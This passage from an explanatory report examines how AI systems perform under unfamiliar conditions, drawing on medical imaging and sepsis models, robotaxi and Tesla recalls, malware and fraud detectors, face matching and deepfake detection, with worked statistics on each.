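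The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under one other common definition and 0.85 under another. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the largest group of admissions, the AUROC was only 0.75. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and these raised the overall AUROC.

### Image models that learn the hospital

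A model that reads medical images can also fail by learning which hospital took the image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on images from the training hospitals and from other hospitals.

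A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart, and about 34% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

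A separate neural network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks would use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. They then tested the networks on new patients from the same hospitals and on the Indiana images.

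| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH 1%, Mount Sinai 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| NIH 0.1%, Mount Sinai 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the network seemed in an internal test and the worse it did in Indiana. The network trained on balanced data did about equally well in both. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the test set there had only 39 pneumonia cases, but they fall steadily as the imbalance grows.

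A hospital that trains a model only on its own images can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of the machine helped predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that collecting all the training images from one region did not prevent the problem either.

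External validation can miss some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learns to detect the tube could do well at hospitals everywhere, because they all use tubes, and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. As with the sepsis model, the useful test uses cases that doctors have not already recognised.

### Twenty pathology models

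Hospital signatures persist in newer models. Many tools for reading tissue slides now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that has learned from huge numbers of mostly unlabelled images and converts each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so two slides can look similar because they show the same disease or because they come from the same laboratory.

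De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether cancer type or medical centre mattered more in how ten pathology models judged images to be similar. For each image, they counted how many of the 50 most similar images showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Cancer type mattered more in only one model, Virchow2, and only slightly. For Phikon-v2, when a simple classifier chose the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest images that led to the error came from the patient's own centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

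In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) examined 20 models using 20,400 image tiles of either tumour or normal tissue. The medical centre a tile came from could be identified from every model's output, with accuracies from 91% to nearly 100%. The team also compared each tile's distance from tiles with the same diagnosis at other centres with its distance from tiles with the other diagnosis at the same centre. The share of tiles for which the centre mattered at least as much as the diagnosis ranged from 9% in the best model to 99% in the worst. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, included for comparison, the share was 35%, lower than for 12 of the 20 pathology models.

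As with the X-rays, information about which hospital a slide came from does harm only when the hospital also helps predict the diagnosis. Buyers seldom know how a developer's training slides were divided between hospitals, so they should ask.

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic kinds of image disturbance and found them consistently more robust than older networks. Medium-sized models did at least as well as larger ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an analysis by Kömen and colleagues in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust. But correcting the stain colours and then adjusting the models' outputs did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

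### Clearance, recalls and planned changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This often doesn't require a clinical trial, so clearance isn't evidence that anyone has tested the software on patients like those at a given hospital.

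Once a device is on sale, its maker must report certain malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries the device may have caused. But missed diagnoses often go unnoticed, so these reports are a poor measure of robustness. Recalls are also a poor measure, because they include software corrections as well as withdrawals from sale, and the reason for one may have nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs.

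A significant change to a cleared device generally needs a new application, which used to make it difficult to update a model in response to shift. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry, and can then make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of a pneumonia tool could plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and release the update only if it passed a test on images from several hospitals.

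Such a plan helps with changes the maker can foresee. It would not help a hospital whose doctors had started ordering blood cultures earlier unless someone there was checking the model's results and told the maker.

### Which clinical uses are most exposed

Software built into one type of scanner and used for one kind of examination receives a narrower range of images than software that accepts images from any machine. A tool that analyzes tissue slides is more exposed to robustness failures if the slides come from many laboratories, because laboratories prepare slides differently. Software that has to answer whatever patients type, such as a medical chatbot, has the widest range of inputs.

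Exposure also depends on where the data comes from. A heart rate from a monitor means much the same in any hospital, but an order for a blood test also reflects what a doctor suspects, how busy the laboratory is and what hospital policy requires. Models that rely on staff decisions are therefore exposed to changes in local practice. A buyer can ask for the list of inputs and mark the ones that exist only because somebody chose to order or record them.

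Exposure also depends on a hospital's patients. The sepsis model performed best where most cases began in the emergency department and worst where patients were sicker and stayed longer. A hospital that takes complicated referrals should expect more unfamiliar cases than the average in a developer's marketing material and ask for results on admitted patients alone.

A shift in the data goes unnoticed for longer when a hospital learns the right answer late or only for some patients. When a tool checks X-rays for broken bones, a specialist who reviews the images may correct its errors within days. Errors in predicting cancer may take years to show, and patients whom the tool clears may never have the biopsy that would prove it wrong. To find such errors sooner, a hospital can have doctors re-examine a small random sample of cleared patients.

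## Roads, factories and other physical settings

In physical settings, exposure to robustness failures depends mostly on how much the operator controls what is in front of the sensor. A factory owner who installs a camera to inspect bottle caps can choose the lamp, shade the lens from daylight, fix the distance to the caps and stop the line when a picture looks odd. The maker of a self-driving car can choose its sensors, but not the weather, the road surface or the other drivers. The same neural network could therefore have very different baseline exposure in the two settings.

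An AI system that stops operating can also do more harm on a road than in a factory, because a stopped car may block an ambulance, while a stopped conveyor belt costs some money.

### What varies on a road

Fog, spray and dust hide objects, and low sun can wash out a camera's picture. Standing water looks much the same whether it is five centimetres deep or fifty. Roadworks close lanes that a self-driving car's map still shows as open. A sensor can also fail or get covered in mud, which affects everything the car detects until someone cleans or repairs the sensor.

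The ordinary traffic rules stop applying at an emergency scene, where an officer's raised hand overrides a green light and flares close a lane that its painted lines still show as open. In October 2026 a Tesla in California drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with the car's driver assistance on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

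People are also hard to predict. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue outside a school and ran into the road between two vehicles. A robotaxi travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

School zones often have a lower speed limit only at certain hours, so the right speed can change while the road looks the same. In October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and makes no finding on the allegation.

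### Rare events in a large fleet

Suppose that a mattress falls off a vehicle in front of a car once per million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a falling mattress about once in 83 years, so most drivers never will. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month would meet ten a month, or one every three days:

expected events = miles driven × events per mile = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

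If the events are independent, the chance that the fleet gets through a month without one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. (The exposure classes that carmakers use describe the situation of a single vehicle, so they don't capture this effect of fleet size.)

If the cars handle 99% of falling mattresses correctly, the fleet will fail about once every ten months. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least this reliable, the company would need them to handle about 300 mattresses without a single failure, which would take 300 million miles, or two and a half years of driving. Developers therefore also stage such events on test tracks and in simulations, though they can only stage events they have thought of.

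Combinations of conditions are harder to foresee than single conditions. Suppose there are 20 unusual conditions, such as fog, a dead sensor or a police officer directing traffic, which can be combined into 1,140 different trios. If each trio occurs once per 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month will meet any particular trio about once in ten months, but it will meet some trio about 114 times a month. After the first month, about 90% of the trios it meets will still be new to it, and after a year about 30% will be.

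These invented figures assume that every trio of conditions is equally common, but in reality some conditions tend to occur together. Fog causes crashes, and crashes bring police cars and closed lanes, so a developer who multiplied the separate rates of fog and emergency scenes would underestimate how often they coincide.

Rare combinations also come to dominate the failures that remain, because developers notice common problems quickly and fix them first.

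### Teslas in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in poor visibility that covered about 2.4 million cars. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage, in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and reports nine crashes, one of them fatal.

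NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD software fails to detect when glare or dust impairs its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. The impairment itself is not the alleged defect. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, in which FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

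Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't be turned into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. The count may also be too low, since Tesla described limits in its data that, in NHTSA's view, could have led it to report too few crashes. In July 2026, NHTSA used *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it can't recognise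 at all. The distances would help to show the system's sensitivity. The mileage would supply part of what is needed to calculate a rate, though it wouldn't show how many of the miles were driven in fog.

The letter excludes conditions that a car can overcome with its own equipment, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. The same weather can therefore count as a difficult condition for one car but not for a better-equipped one.

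The driver is the main safeguard, but NHTSA says the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known FSD could no longer cope. The investigation was still open in October 2026, and NHTSA had not concluded that the cars were defective.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless taxis driving past while the lights were flashing.

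The cars had often stopped for the school buses before driving past them. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that its software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a waiting car might be in the bus's way, the car drove on. Moving aside is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out, but dangerous when a school bus has its stop arm extended. The failure was therefore partly due to a badly designed rule, not just unfamiliar inputs.

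In December 2025 Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars, a figure from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Waymo owns the cars, so the "recall" was a software update that it had finished in November.

Waymo cars continued to pass buses after the update. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes one case on 19 December and reports at least 22 in Austin since the start of the school year. On 12 January, a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

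According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA announced on 9 November 2026 that it was reviewing whether the update had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than it seems, because police can only cite violations that somebody sees or records, and hardly any school buses run during the summer holidays.

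### Floods, closed lanes and power cuts

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but still let it drive into the water. The error came after the software had recognised the hazard, so better cameras alone would not have fixed it.

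Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It then recalled 3,791 cars. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported that the full remedy was still in development.

Roadworks have been a more persistent problem. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, covers a June recall after cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. A day later, a car briefly drove onto the hard shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.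 California banned Waymo from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped motorway trips nationwide.

Waymo filed two recalls in November, one over closed lanes and one over cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. All the cars run similar software, so a weakness found in one is probably present in thousands.

| Condition | Vehicles | Remedy so far | Latest status |
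|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in glare, fog or dust | 3,203,754 | Software update, extent unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | Engineering analysis open, October 2026 |
| Waymo and school buses | 3,067 recalled, 2,895 in the later inquiry | Software update | NHTSA reviewing the update, November 2026 |
| Waymo and flooded roads | 3,791 | Weather restrictions and new maps | Full remedy in development, May 2026 |
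| Waymo and closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | No motorway trips | Restriction in place, November 2026 |

In the last two rows, Waymo kept its cars away from the problem without making them better at handling it. This is reasonable, and Waymo can do it within hours because it owns the fleet. Tesla's cars belong to their drivers, who decide where and in what weather to use FSD. But restrictions only help against foreseeable conditions. Forecasters can warn of heavy rain, but Waymo may get no notice that police are about to close a lane.

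In December 2025, widespread power cuts in San Francisco left robotaxis stopped in traffic, causing gridlock. The mattress calculation assumed that events are independent, but when a power cut knocks out traffic lights across a district, every car there meets the same rare condition within minutes. If they all request remote help, the assistants can't keep up. A company that planned its staffing from the monthly average would have far too few people that day.

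### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymo claims a much better safety record than human drivers. The latest figure, which Rivers repeats, is 95% fewer serious crashes. An earlier figure in the Los Angeles Times, based on 170 million driverless miles, is that Waymo is 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, which would mean about 92% fewer such crashes.

Waymo produced both figures and has an interest in the result, which depends on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. Robotaxis work in selected cities and avoid some kinds of weather, so a fair comparison needs people driving on similar roads in similar conditions. The figures could still be right, and the differences are large enough to remain even if the comparison contains a good deal of error.

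The mileage is also too low to support strong conclusions about deaths. Road accidents in the US kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a fleet would average only about two deaths in 170 million miles, and would have about a 13% chance of having none.

A very good average can coexist with poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose that 2% of serious crashes by human drivers happen at floods, closures and similar scenes. A fleet that had five times as many crashes as people in those conditions, and a tenth as many everywhere else, would have a total of:

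(0.98 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 5) = 0.198

That is about 80% fewer crashes than people have, so nobody could detect the weakness from the total.

Crash rates also leave out failures that happen not to cause a crash. The eleven incidents in closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count against Waymo in a crash comparison, although workers may have been standing in those lanes. Someone judging exposure should look at both the crash record, which shows how the cars perform with all of Waymo's restrictions in place, and the recalls, which show what conditions the cars encounter when those restrictions fall short.

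### Attacks on traffic signs

Nobody in these incidents was trying to fool the car. Researchers have shown that stickers and printed patterns can make a recognition model miss a stop sign or detect a sign that isn't there. They mostly tested these attacks on academic models, which process one picture at a time.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of physical attacks on the traffic sign recognition systems in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they often failed on other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

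They think one reason is memory. Many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the system in nearly every picture as the car approaches. Suppose the car takes 20 pictures and the attack works on 90% of them. If the pictures were independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout would be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the fake has to fool the system only once. A fake that works on just 10% of pictures would succeed 88% of the time. Successive pictures resemble each other, so the real difference is probably smaller.

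A buyer can find out whether a published attack works on a commercial car only by testing the actual product, and testing it again after updates. Vandals can reach any road sign, but few people would make money by hiding one.

### Changing the light in a factory

The inspection camera above the bottle caps has none of these problems, but its surroundings still change a little. Lamps dim with age, sunlight comes through an open loading door, and a cleaner may knock the camera. The supplier may switch to a slightly shinier plastic.

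Factories have few pictures of defects, so many inspection systems learn only what good products look like and mark anything unusual. These systems can mark a new reflection as if it were a scratch. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this kind of inspection, with more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios. The benchmark includes test pictures taken under changed lighting.

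The best methods tested on the new benchmark averaged below 60% on a measure of how well the marked areas cover the real defects. On an older, easier benchmark, leading methods had become so good that they often differed by less than a percentage point. The low score shows that a task can be hard even in a controlled setting, but not how much a change in lighting hurts performance, because the new benchmark also has transparent objects, overlapping objects and very small defects.

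Factory owners can measure the effect of light more easily than carmakers can. They can dim the lamp by a fifth, then open the loading door, and run the same hundred good and bad caps past the camera under each condition. They will also notice some failures quickly. If a line makes 10,000 caps an hour and a new reflection raises the share of good caps it rejects from 0.1% to 2%, the reject bin will receive about 200 good caps an hour instead of 10. Missed defects are harder to spot, so staff should regularly send a few caps with known defects down the line.

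A mobile robot in the same building is more exposed than the camera, since it encounters people, pallets and wet floors. A robot that works outdoors on a farm or building site has most of the problems of a car, though it usually moves more slowly and can stop more safely.

### Drones under jamming and deception

Military drones operate in an uncontrolled environment against an enemy who tries to make them fail. Jamming drowns out the radio link to the pilot or the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, and spoofing replaces those signals with false ones. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. Pilots controlled most of these drones remotely, so the figure shows how hostile conditions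 are for drones in general, not how often AI fails.

Jamming is one reason armies want drones that can steer themselves for the last part of a flight. Bondar (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial.

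A drone that no longer needs a radio link depends more on its camera, and the enemy can block or fool that too, with smoke, camouflage nets or wooden copies of tanks. The enemy also sees which decoys the drones hit and can build more of those, so a success rate measured this month may overstate next month's.

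## Fraud, malware and identity checks

Criminals adapt to fraud filters, virus scanners and identity checks, and they can often try again within minutes at almost no cost. Suppose a ticket website refuses orders above $500 from new accounts. A thief with a stolen card tries to spend $600, is refused, and then succeeds with $450, which counts as evasion because only the input has changed.

If the thief posts the trick on a forum, hundreds of others may copy it. Soon most $450 orders from new accounts, which used to come mainly from ordinary fans, are fraudulent, a change known as concept shift. The website can't solve the problem by refusing $450 orders too, because it would turn away the fans and the thieves would move on to $400.

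People who write malware (software built to do harm) can test it against detectors before releasing it. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that they often upload early versions to public services such as VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products, and change the code until nothing detects it.

### Why random tests flatter malware detectors

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a researcher collects five years of apps and splits them at random into training and test sets, the training set will contain relatives of nearly every malicious app in the test set. When a new family appears after a detector is deployed, the detector's training data contains no relatives of it.

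*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the best-known rules for time-ordered tests. Every training app must be older than every test app, a rule that earlier researchers had already proposed. The harmless and malicious apps must also date from the same months, because a detector could otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware.

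The share of apps that are malware affects a detector's *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 18 false ones, a precision of 82%. If 500 are malicious, it raises 400 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 98%.

In an extended version of the work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a simple linear detector, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same inputs. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware caught:

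F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the time-ordered test, both detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and then left unchanged for four years. The yearly figures below are close to averages of the monthly scores.

| F1 | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all five years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Apps from 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Apps from 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Apps from 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
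| Apps from 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Drebin's score stayed at about 0.75 for nine months, so a buyer who ran a nine-month trial would have seen no problem. The score then fell to 0.62 in the last quarter of 2015 and 0.50 in the next quarter. It recovered to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 before dropping to 0.14 in the fourth.

### Detectors that get quieter as they get worse

Newer benchmarks cover longer periods. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built *LAMDA*, a collection of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which did best on the held-out apps.

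| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector raised fewer false alarms as it got worse at catching malware. Users complain about false alarms but not about malware they haven't noticed, so the owner of this detector could easily have thought it was improving.

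The averages hide large differences between years. Malware also makes up a far larger share of LAMDA than of an app store, which inflates F1 but not the last two columns, because those measure malicious and harmless apps separately. Both LAMDA and TESSERACT leave out apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged. These are probably among the hardest to classify, so a detector may do worse in practice than in these tests. Both datasets also count malware that no product has ever detected as harmless.

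In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of malware detector only on Android apps from 2013. When the detectors used information read from the app's files, their F1 score was about 90% on apps from 2014, about 40% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and between 28% and 36% on later ones. Harmless apps changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their code was organised, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. A detector would therefore lose some accuracy even if criminals stopped adapting.

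Some newer systems run an app and judge its behaviour. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that do this without training on labelled apps. They were still about 91% accurate on apps from 2021, while an older detector's accuracy had fallen from 92% in 2017 to 62%. However, the models behind such agents may have learned from text written after 2021, including descriptions of the malware in the test. If so, the comparison breaks TESSERACT's first rule. The agents also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some apps misbehave only under certain conditions.

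Windows malware seems to change more slowly. In *AsmRAG* (2026), an established Windows detector's F1 fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. But this average doesn't show how well detectors handle the most careful attackers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with that dataset catches 94.48% of ordinary malicious test files at a false alarm rate of 1%, but does substantially worse on those 6,315.

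### Payments that nobody can check

An analyst can take a blocked file apart to see whether it was harmful, but a shop that blocks a payment usually can't find out whether the customer was honest.

Even for payments that go through, the evidence arrives late. The usual sign of fraud is a *chargeback*, a refund that a bank makes after a cardholder disputes a payment. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the delay at nearly a month. Some cardholders never notice a fraudulent payment, and others dispute genuine ones because the goods disappointed them. Because of the delay, fraud models miss the most recent patterns, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018). Investigators can label some payments sooner, but they have time to check only a small share of alerts, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline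 and related issues* (2022).

A fraud detector's precision can be underestimated when fraudulent accounts are labelled late. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detector flagged 466 accounts, of which only 81 were on a list of known fraudsters, so its precision appeared to be 17%. The researchers then reviewed 20 of the other 385 accounts. The company had since deactivated all 20, and its case notes suggested payment fraud. From this, the researchers estimate that the precision was at least 87%. Deactivation reflects the company's judgement and doesn't prove fraud, but the true precision was almost certainly far higher than 17%.

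Blocked payments are a harder problem, because waiting doesn't show whether they were fraudulent. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month trial of Daredevil, software that asks customers to scan their payment card with their phone. Daredevil checked 12,474 payments that an app had flagged as suspicious. It passed 7,612, of which 12 led to chargebacks, and blocked the other 4,862.

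The paper's false negative rate of 0.16% is 12 divided by 7,612. The term normally means the share of all frauds that got through, but nobody knows how many of the blocked payments were frauds. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the 12 chargebacks were the only frauds among the payments that passed.

| Share of blocked payments that were fraud | Frauds blocked | Share of frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked | Share of genuine payments blocked |
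|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,862 | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 2,431 | 0.5% | 2,431 | 24% |
| 1% | 49 | 20% | 4,813 | 39% |

All three rows are consistent with the same 12 chargebacks. Daredevil is nearly perfect in the first row, but in the last it misses a fifth of the frauds and turns away about 99 honest customers for every thief. The app didn't share its data on wrongly blocked customers, so the trial can't show which row is most accurate.

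The same gap can lead a company to underestimate how many genuine applicants it wrongly flags. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulates a company that believes it flags 5% of them, when the true figure is much higher. If a company also retrains its model as though everyone it blocked was a fraudster, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes.

One remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that the system would block. In the Daredevil trial, 2% would have been about 97 payments, enough to estimate the share of blocked payments that were fraudulent to within about 10 percentage points. If half of the 97 had been fraudulent and worth $60 each, the fraud would have cost about $2,900.

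### Face matching

An identity check has to establish that a face matches the one on record and that a real person is in front of the camera. Software that is excellent at matching faces can still be useless at spotting fakes. A good deepfake of an account holder looks like the account holder, so an accurate face matcher will probably accept it.

NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* test these abilities separately. The FRTE programme tests identity matching, and the FATE programme covers image analysis. FRTE has a verification test, in which software compares two photographs, and an identification test, in which it searches a large collection for a match.

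*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) tested face identification software mainly on 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled" photographs of 12.3 million people, with three smaller sets of less controlled ones. A high rank on the main set doesn't show how software will handle a selfie taken in a dark room.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, announced in August 2026 that it had achieved top results in the latest identification test. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds the company's claim that it made over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry did. These are a vendor's claims about an official test, and readers can't tell from the percentage how many errors remain, because a fall from 5% to 3% and one from 0.05% to 0.03% are both reductions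 of 40%.

The leading companies in the verification test were largely the same in two successive reports, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. But a product's rank can depend on the type of photograph. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one algorithm ranked 131st at matching border photographs with kiosk images and 178th at matching visa photographs with border photographs. Buyers should therefore look at the results for images like their own.

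### Fake faces and voices outside the laboratory

Deepfake detectors have done much worse on real-world material than in academic tests. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, all flagged by people as possible fakes in 2024. They tested freely available detectors on this material, then trained them further on 60% of it and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROC scores for one such detector for each medium and for the best commercial system.

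| | Academic test data | Material from 2024 | After further training | Best commercial system, material from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video (GenConViT) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio (P3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images (NPR) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

On average, the scores of the freely available detectors fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. Because guessing scores 0.5, a fall of half from a perfect score means that the detector has become useless. (The paper gives a fall of 50% for video, but its own table implies about 41%.)

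Further training helped a lot with video and audio. But all the material dates from 2024, so the results don't show how long the improvement would last as people adopted new ways of making fakes.

The collection is probably harder to classify than the material most detectors are used on, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. A bank that asks for a selfie in good light has an easier task. The audio scores may also overstate how well the commercial systems perform, since the team sometimes labelled a recording as fake only if two commercial detectors agreed.

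Adding background music, which anyone can do, lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises newer tests with similar results. In a benchmark from Sumsub, an identity-checking company, simple changes to image quality defeated most freely available detectors. On the Chameleon benchmark, the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance on images that had fooled people.

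The size of the drop varies between tests. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector whose AUROC was about 99% on two laboratory datasets but 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a collection from the internet.

Accuracy figures can also mislead. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that one simple detector correctly classified 63% of the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024. But 61% of the images were fake, so labelling every image "fake" would have been almost as accurate. The paper's own versions of such detectors came close to the 82% accuracy of the best commercial detector.

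Even the best audio system would raise mostly false alarms on a bank's telephone line. It caught 84% of fakes, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 8% of genuine recordings. If the bank received 10,000 calls a day and 10 used a fake voice, the system would catch about eight of them but also flag some 800 genuine callers. Staff could use a flag as a reason to ask another security question, but it would not be enough to justify ending the call.

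### Content moderation

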